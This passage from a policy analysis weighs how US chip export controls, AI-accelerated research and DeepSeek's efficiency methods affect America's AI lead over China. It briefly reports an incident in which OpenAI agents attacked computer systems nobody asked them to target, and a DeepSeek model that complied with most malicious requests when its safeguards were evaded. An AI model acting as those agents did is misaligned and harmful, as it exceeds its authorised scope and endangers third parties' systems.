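| c = 2.5, a = 3 | 7.5 | 56 | 19 |
| c = 5, a = 10 | 50 | 2,500 | 250 |

The third row is the most favorable to Anthropic, giving a lead of 14.3 months for an 11-fold ratio. It is arguably also the fairest, because the 11-fold figure compares whole countries, whose chip stocks grow more slowly. The last row, which uses Anson Ho's tenfold guess for algorithms, gives a lead of only about seven months.

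An 11-fold ratio would give a 24-month lead only if Chinese laboratories were using methods 28 months out of date on the first row, or 18 months on the third. Fast followers have usually caught up much sooner, as they did with OpenAI's o1.

The size of the existing lead also matters. Chinese developers took eight months to match GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. At the first pair of growth rates, an eight-month lag corresponds to about a 5.2-fold gap in effective compute. To produce a 12-month lead, closing the leaks would have to multiply that gap by about 2.3, which is believable if distillation and foreign chips help China as much as Anthropic thinks. A 24-month lead would require multiplying the gap by about 27.

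So the upper end of the range depends on compounding. Tadepalli's equation from the first section gives a rough estimate of its strength. A follower with the same number of staff as the leader, one-eleventh of the research compute and no ability to copy would improve its algorithms at 34% of the leader's pace, or about 1.45-fold a year if the leader's algorithms improve threefold. With its compute growing fourfold a year, the follower's effective compute would grow 5.8-fold.

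In Anthropic's scenario, the lead is the time China will take to reach what the United States has in 2028, so it should be calculated from China's own growth rate. At 5.8-fold a year, China needs 16 months to cover an 11-fold gap. The gap in algorithms keeps widening, and the lag exceeds 24 months after about a year and a half. On these assumptions, the lead could reach Anthropic's upper figure of 24 months by 2028.

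The result changes a lot if the follower can copy. If published papers, departing employees and distillation make up for half of its shortfall in algorithmic progress, the lag starts at about 13.6 months and takes about five years to reach 24. Chip controls don't directly stop this copying, which helps to explain why Anthropic pairs them with action on distillation.

### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

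Most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development appeared after Anthropic published its paper. Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent several months inside Anthropic investigating the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its November 2026 report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that research done by AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

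Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that she thinks the company has already crossed it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher at Anthropic can do.

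A speed-up at Anthropic could have a different cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, a year after OpenAI did. Some evidence on the earlier speed-up fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that speed-up in three of four measures. The exception tests models with only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Followers can copy a training method, so a gain of this kind need not compound.

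But reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, the error its models make in predicting text, although he recognised that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this error does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. So the sharp acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found from February 2026 points to a large improvement in OpenAI's pretraining.

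The faster pace may have come from a backlog. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. The pace would slow again once the backlog was gone. This explains the timing well, and the figures so far cannot rule it out.

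Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited its newest model's strong results to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. If the October account is right, more compute still led to better models, which supports the first step of Anthropic's argument but leaves the last step unproved.

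There is strong evidence that the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI is real. The evidence that AI caused most of it is good for Anthropic, where METR had inside access, and weaker elsewhere. For the lead over China, the cause matters less than whether Chinese laboratories also speed up.

Suppose the leader has 11 times the follower's compute, and growth in the leader's effective compute speeds up from 12-fold a year to 144-fold. If the follower's continues to grow 12-fold a year, the leader will have 132 times as much effective compute after one year, and the follower will need another 23.6 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. This is near the top of Anthropic's range. But if the follower's growth speeds up by the same amount, the lag falls to 5.8 months, from 11.6 months before either side accelerated.

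Chips favour the first outcome, because a laboratory needs many of them to run thousands of AI researchers. Other factors favour the second. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to OpenAI's figures, including the view that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration. Unlike data centres, efficient methods can leak. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories also already use American models to speed up their research, so every better model that American companies sell widely may help Chinese laboratories a little.

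### What the extra months are for

The clearest use of a lead is in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A one-year lead gives defenders a year to find and fix flaws before a rival has an equally good tool. Each month of lead helps them, even if the lead is temporary.

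Anthropic also expects the lead to bring a military advantage, because it thinks a government can field a new capability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks of a model acquiring it. Ding disputes this. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds in ChinAI that China has been slower than the United States to adopt cloud computing, and that its adoption rate across all businesses is about half the American rate. If armed forces need ten years to absorb a technology, a lead of one or two years in the underlying models gives a much smaller military advantage.

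Ding is less persuasive about timing. He mocks Amodei for always predicting that transformative AI is two years away, but he wrote in May 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. His historical cases are also a weak guide to cyberattacks, which an attacker can launch as soon as the software works.

The third purpose is safety. Anthropic argues that when Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models.

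By September 2026 Amodei wanted American companies to slow down deliberately. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, and that coordination would make this possible without giving up the American lead. If Chinese laboratories do not slow down, each extra year that American ones take shortens the lead by a year. One extra year would use up a 12-month lead, and two would use up a 24-month lead. Because the existing lead is only several months, American laboratories could slow down for that long and stay ahead only if the lead became much larger or Chinese laboratories also slowed down.

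In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Racing, cooperation and the missing finish line

A lead over China would not end the race among American companies. Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei's plan, describes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money with few restraints. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same reasons to hurry if China were two years behind. The incident that Amodei says alarmed him in 2026 happened at OpenAI, when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

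Fear of losing the lead can also weaken regulation at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments and companies use the race to justify dropping safety rules, on the assumption that speed produces a lasting lead. He thinks AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He is criticizing deregulation rather than chip controls, and Anthropic wants more safety regulation, so his criticism applies only partly to its paper. But a politician who accepts that the US must stay 12 to 24 months ahead can use that goal to argue against any rule that might slow American laboratories.

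Ding doubts that a large American lead is safer. He cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams increases the danger when capability matters little but can reduce it when capability matters a lot. That result concerns the number of competitors rather than the gap between the first and the second, so it is only weak evidence against Anthropic's proposal.

Ding's point about cooperation is stronger. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States is far ahead. Ding replies in ChinAI that tighter chip controls will undermine those talks, especially if the two countries come to rely on features built into chips to verify an agreement. China would have to trust American hardware after Washington had used it against China for years. Ding grants that the benefit of the controls may outweigh the harm to cooperation but says Anthropic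 ought to acknowledge that harm. So far the controls have not prevented all cooperation. In September 2026, with many of them still in force, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline requires much less of either side than a verified limit on training would.

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the United States would be leading in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He accepts that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression. But he finds no explanation of how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, given that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

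Other critics reject the idea of a race. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, draws on the work of its co-founder Milton Mueller to argue that there is no finish line at which one country gains ultimate power. It sees only gradual improvements that require more and more energy, and doubts that a lead of six or nine months in computing power would decide a war between the United States and China. It adds that faster chips and better intelligence did not bring the United States a strategic victory over Iran.

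Anthropic agrees that the competition has no finish line and describes it as a continuing contest for advantage, in which case a lead is worth having only while it lasts. The disagreement is about how much a country can do with a lead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They think a country that adopts AI well and makes its institutions resilient might gain more than one whose best model is a year newer. Their argument applies better to economic growth than to finding software vulnerabilities, where one team with a better model can do a lot of damage before institutions adapt.

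### Where the developers stand

Most large American developers cite competition with China, but they use it to argue for different policies. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle a global competition. Abiri reads both as arguments for lighter regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned distillation attacks. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan to pace the frontier, but that plan covers much more than chips, and approving of it is not the same as endorsing tighter export controls.

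Anthropic has been unusually firm in its support for export controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's support for stronger controls put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. In testimony to the Senate in December 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, considers the controls futile. He argues that China can combine weaker chips and that the United States will lose its place in world markets if its companies cannot sell in China.

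Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories whose models cost less, and all three of its requests would help its business. Fewer chips would weaken those rivals, rules against distillation would protect its product, and government promotion of American AI would bring it customers abroad. Karpf observes that Anthropic was leading the field and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace, with talk of a potential market of $30 trillion. It went public in November 2026. Ding adds that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic's position now work there or hope to. Those who work there include former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy.

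Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone that far. Because of the ban, Anthropic now has few sales to lose if relations between the US and China get worse.

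## DeepSeek and the argument from algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory can train a leading model on few chips, restricting its supply may achieve little. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example behind this argument. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1 level with OpenAI's o1.

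DeepSeek clearly used its chips well, but whether better algorithms can erase a lead in compute depends on whether a new method helps small developers as much as large ones, how fast it spreads, and whether a shortage of chips leads to more such methods.

### What V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip with links slow enough to be allowed under the October 2022 rule. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million. *LLMs4All* cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4.

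The $5.576 million covers a single training run. DeepSeek's report excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is based on an assumed rental price, so it doesn't show what the company paid for its chips. It also doesn't cover the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training. If DeepSeek owned the 50,000 Nvidia chips that press reports attributed to it, together they could have done V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of work in about 56 hours.

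Ordinary progress also explains much of the difference in cost from GPT-4. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, the cost of a given level of performance would fall about twelvefold over the 21 months between the two releases. That would bring GPT-4's cost down to between $4 million and $8 million. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but by much less than a factor of ten.

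### How V3 saved compute and memory

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes at each step. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of each layer. V3, a mixture-of-experts model, replaces the largest part of most layers with many smaller networks called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits the token and sends the token to the best eight. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

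Training cost depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so V3 cost about one-eighteenth as much to train as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. The saving is smaller when V3 is compared with an ordinary model that performs as well, because that model needs far fewer than 671 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate from the research literature of about a twofold saving.

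A router can waste chips by sending most tokens to a few experts while the others sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, lowering it when the expert receives too many tokens and raising it when the expert receives too few. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how it weights their outputs.

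V3's compressed attention saves memory. As a model writes, it refers back to earlier tokens, and to avoid repeating work it stores two lists of numbers for each one. The key helps to determine how relevant the token is, and the value carries its information. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 replaces both lists with a single shorter one, c:

c = W_down × h

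k = W_K × c and v = W_V × c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W_down is a learned matrix that compresses it into c. Two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V, rebuild the key k and the value v when the model uses them. The cache holds only c and a small extra key for the token's position. The smaller cache lets a chip serve more users or handle longer texts, but it does little to reduce the compute needed for pretraining.

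DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so software scales each set of numbers until the largest fits. If one number is unusually large, this scaling brings the rest close to zero, and they lose accuracy. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling small groups separately, in strips of 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

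The H800 also lost accuracy when adding up the results, because it kept only about 14 bits of precision in its running totals. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. It tested the whole method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

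A developer who learns to train at 8 bits instead of 16 can get up to twice the useful work from a chip without changing its legal status. The US thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), which is the same in both formats for a chip that works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The fourth method dealt with the H800's communication problem. V3's experts sit on many chips in different servers, so tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation, which would have left the chips idle half the time. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches of data at different stages of training, so that the chip computes on one while the other is in transit. If DualPipe hides all the communication, it cuts training time by up to half. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers and reserved part of each chip for managing traffic.

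R1 added reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation, generates several answers to each question and compares each one's score with the group's average. This saves the memory and compute that common alternatives use for a second large model, which they train to estimate what score to expect.

DeepSeek's engineering largely overcame the slow links between its chips, but V3 still needed about as much compute as a standard calculation predicts. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary scaling formulas to V3's size and data and estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives a similar result. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each H800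 therefore averaged about a third of its 16-bit peak speed, or a sixth of its 8-bit peak.

### What V4 changed, and the chips behind it

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two versions in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both can work with a million tokens at once.

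The main change is to attention. Some layers merge the stored keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, then use a quick scoring step to choose which entries to consult. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and consult every entry. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. The smaller cache particularly helps a country short of high-bandwidth memory, and long chains of reasoning take less computation and memory to generate.

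V4 also improved on V3's overlapping of communication and computation. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep communication from slowing about 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation. Faster links bring little further benefit. This supports the 2023 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to stop using link speed as a criterion, since good software can make up for slow links much more easily than for missing computing power.

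DeepSeek's training compute grew from V3 to V4, but more slowly than the frontier's. By the same rule of thumb, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3's had 16 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, which would be 8.5-fold over those 16 months. DeepSeek's largest run therefore fell a further factor of 2.9 behind the trend, which by itself would add about five months to its lag (at c = 4 and a = 3, the growth rates from the first section).

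DeepSeek nonetheless estimates that V4-Pro is only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The next section compares this estimate with the US government's. If DeepSeek is roughly right, something made up for much of the missing compute, possibly better methods, more training after pretraining, or what DeepSeek learned from American models.

Better chips may also have helped, but accounts of what DeepSeek used conflict. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia.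 The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the official also predicted DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend processors.

Technical evidence favours the American official's account. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves a detectable pattern in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found patterns in both versions of V4 that match Blackwell chips. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It identifies the chip that generated the starting numbers, so other chips could have done some or all of the training, but a laboratory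 would normally use the same cluster for both. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months.

V4 is therefore weaker evidence for the power of algorithms than V3 was. If it did train on Blackwells, some of DeepSeek's progress came from chips that the controls were meant to withhold. DeepSeek may come to rely less on Nvidia, though. A Huawei-led team claims it used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

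### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *Algorithmic progress in language models* is the source of the roughly threefold annual rate in the lag formula. Ho and colleagues fitted equations relating the performance of hundreds of published models to their size, training data and date. They attributed the improvement that size and data did not explain to algorithms, and estimated a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They also tested whether newer algorithms change how steeply performance rises with scale. A model with only this effect fitted the data about as well as one with no algorithmic progress, so they judged the effect negligible.

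*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached the opposite conclusion through experiments. The researchers took a small modern language model, swapped out one improvement at a time, such as its method of normalising data or of adjusting parameters, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, which is a reason not to multiply the savings from DeepSeek's methods either.

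They next trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 implies that switching to Transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data gives a further 3.7-fold reduction, which also depends on scale. Adding the changes that work equally well at any size brings the total reduction to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

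For a developer doing a tiny training run of about 10^16 operations, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over the whole period. Under Moore's law, transistor counts double every two years, which is a 32-fold increase over ten years.

The two studies disagree partly because the biggest models in the historical record are also the newest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of scale from the effect of date. Experiments can separate the two, but the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation. The main result holds even if the measured difference between the two networks changes by 25%. However, the experiments leave out better training data and reinforcement learning, and the analysis stops in 2023, so it omits much of what DeepSeek and its rivals have done since.

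*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with an extreme case. The standard model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping a developer once A exceeds T.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and both have algorithms of quality 5. If capability is compute times algorithm quality, the leader's is 500 and the follower's is 50, a tenfold gap. If algorithm quality then improves to 50 for both, the leader's capability rises to 5,000. The follower's rises only to 100, because its compute limits the algorithm quality it can use to 10. The gap is now 50-fold, although both sides have the same algorithms.

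Scale dependence lengthens the lag that a given compute ratio produces. If compute grows fourfold a year, an 11-fold ratio gives a lag of 11.6 months when algorithms improve threefold a year, and 13.5 months when they improve 2.1-fold. If all further gains came from running existing methods on more chips, the lag would be 20.8 months, well within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. The actual lag is probably much shorter, since many of V3's savings do not require a frontier-sized run.

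### Whether small budgets catch up

An argument from diminishing returns leads to the opposite expectation. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from the same progress, with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. They predict each model's error from a scaling law:

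L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the error in predicting text and C is effective compute. The error cannot fall below 1.7, however large C becomes. The rich developer's advantage grows at first, but with these numbers it peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the rich developer's error is approaching 1.7 while the poor developer's can still fall much further. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

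The gap in error can shrink while the gap in time grows. The poor developer's effective compute rises 3.92-fold a year, and the rich one's rises 14-fold. After five years, the poor developer would need another 4.7 years to reach the rich one's level at that point. After ten years, it would need another 9.3. This reference measures the lead in months, and by that measure the lead keeps growing. The model doesn't show whether the extra months would still benefit a government that wants to stay ahead.

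Members of the same research group addressed that problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if two developers' scores converge even though their compute grows at different exponential rates. In symbols, a measure P is meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for any growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀. They prove that every measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, is meek. A measure with no maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided its growth is reasonably smooth. On all other measures, which they call "mighty", a gap persists.

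For the same skill, a cheap model may eventually seem as good as an expensive one to some users but not to others. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and cares only how often it is right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually seem as good to this engineer as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible at an acceptable error rate, and will keep noticing the difference between the two models.

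Reliability works in a similar way. Under a common scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 99% to 99.5% correct hardly shows on a test, but it can determine whether an agent succeeds at a task with hundreds of steps.

Diminishing returns are a good argument against expecting a permanent American advantage in routine uses of AI, but a weaker one where users want ever longer or more difficult work. Gundlach and colleagues also limited their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and were unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model can go beyond human examples. Nor is China a "meek" developer in their sense, since its spending on compute is growing.

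### Shared and private gains

In the lag formula, a new method changes how far behind the follower is only if just one side has it. For example, a method might make each chip three times as useful while compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms otherwise improve threefold a year.

| Who uses the new method | Lag at R = 4 | Lag at R = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 6.7 months | 11.6 months |
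| Only the follower | 1.4 months | 6.3 months |
| Only the leader | 12.0 months | 16.9 months |

If both sides adopt a method at the same time, the lag between them stays the same. Cheap models like V3 make the access effect described by Pilz and colleagues easy to see. The performance effect, which lets the leader build more capable models, is harder to see because American laboratories rarely say which methods they have adopted.

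If only the follower has the method, its lag falls by 5.3 months until the leader learns it. To cancel the leader's 11-fold compute advantage, the follower would need algorithms 11 times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, its methods would have to be about 26 months ahead of the best American ones. V3's methods were impressive, but there is no sign of a lead near that large.

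DeepSeek has made most of its methods public. It published the designs of V3 and V4 along with the models, and released the code for V4's communication system. In KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?*, one professional praised DeepSeek for fully disclosing V4's context compression. Others were building on the design within months. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (September 2026) modifies a known technique for faster text generation so that it works with V4's compressed attention.

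DeepSeek also borrows from others' research. V4 uses Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon replaces an older method in most of the network, and DeepSeek says it makes training faster and more stable.

The leading American laboratories publish much less about their methods than DeepSeek does, which at present favours the United States. They can adopt DeepSeek's ideas at once, while DeepSeek has to reconstruct theirs. Openness brings DeepSeek users, recruits and outside improvements to its models, but it also means that its discoveries do little to shorten its lag. The exception is a method designed around a particular weakness in Chinese hardware, such as slow links between chips, because an American laboratory with faster links has less use for it. If Chinese laboratories became as secretive as American ones, their efficiency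 gains would be a bigger threat to the US lead.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

DualPipe is the best example of a shortage leading to a new method. The H800's slow links existed only because of the October 2022 rule, and DeepSeek wrote much of V3's software to work around those links. The controls clearly affected what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. It is harder to show that the controls increased progress overall, because the same engineers might have made other discoveries with better chips.

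*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers increased their output of papers on saving compute and memory relative to American researchers. Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers made their own copies of projects related to language models on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, in the five weeks before and after four American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

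These findings are associations, and the measures are rough. Jin and colleagues infer developers' locations from the time of day, so they cannot distinguish programmers in China from others who are active at the same hours. They compare numbers of papers, but China's total output of AI research was growing quickly anyway. The five weeks after the December 2024 controls also include the release of V3, which gave Chinese developers a good reason to copy code even without the controls. Copying a project is a sign of interest in open models, but it does not show that the developer has invented a more efficient one.

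A shortage of compute also makes research harder. By Tadepalli's equation, a laboratory with equal staff but a tenth of the leader's research compute advances at about 35% of the leader's pace. Scarcity would be an advantage only if it made each researcher's work more than about 2.8 times as productive. It may lead people to choose better problems, but a few well-known successes are not enough evidence for an effect that large. The calculation leaves out copying, which narrows the disadvantage whether or not scarcity makes people more inventive.

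Scarcity might instead lead researchers to different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that existing algorithms may work best at large scale because researchers in an industry that was getting more compute every year looked for methods that would use it. If so, laboratories that expect to remain short of chips could look for methods that work well at small scale, and might find some that the leaders have overlooked. DeepSeek's work on long texts is a possible example, since it reduces the need for memory that China has trouble getting. The leaders could adopt such methods too, but might gain less from them.

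### Chips for experiments and for users

V3's reported cost excludes the experiments used to develop its methods, which also required chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. A laboratory that cannot run large tests may therefore abandon the ideas that would help it most. It can wait for better-equipped laboratories to find and publish those ideas, but it then remains behind them.

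DeepSeek has never claimed that efficiency freed it from needing chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the ban on advanced chips five months before V3 came out. When DeepSeek launched V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Digital Pakistan, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek expected V4's capacity to remain limited until Huawei shipped large numbers of its new Ascend 950 systems in the second half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

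Executives have reasons to complain about chip shortages, which can help them explain high prices or win government support. DeepSeek's pricing also makes its reported shortage harder to assess. A month after launching V4-Pro, the company made a 75% discount on the model permanent without saying whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made this possible. Either the shortage had eased sooner than expected, or DeepSeek was willing to sell scarce capacity cheaply to gain users.

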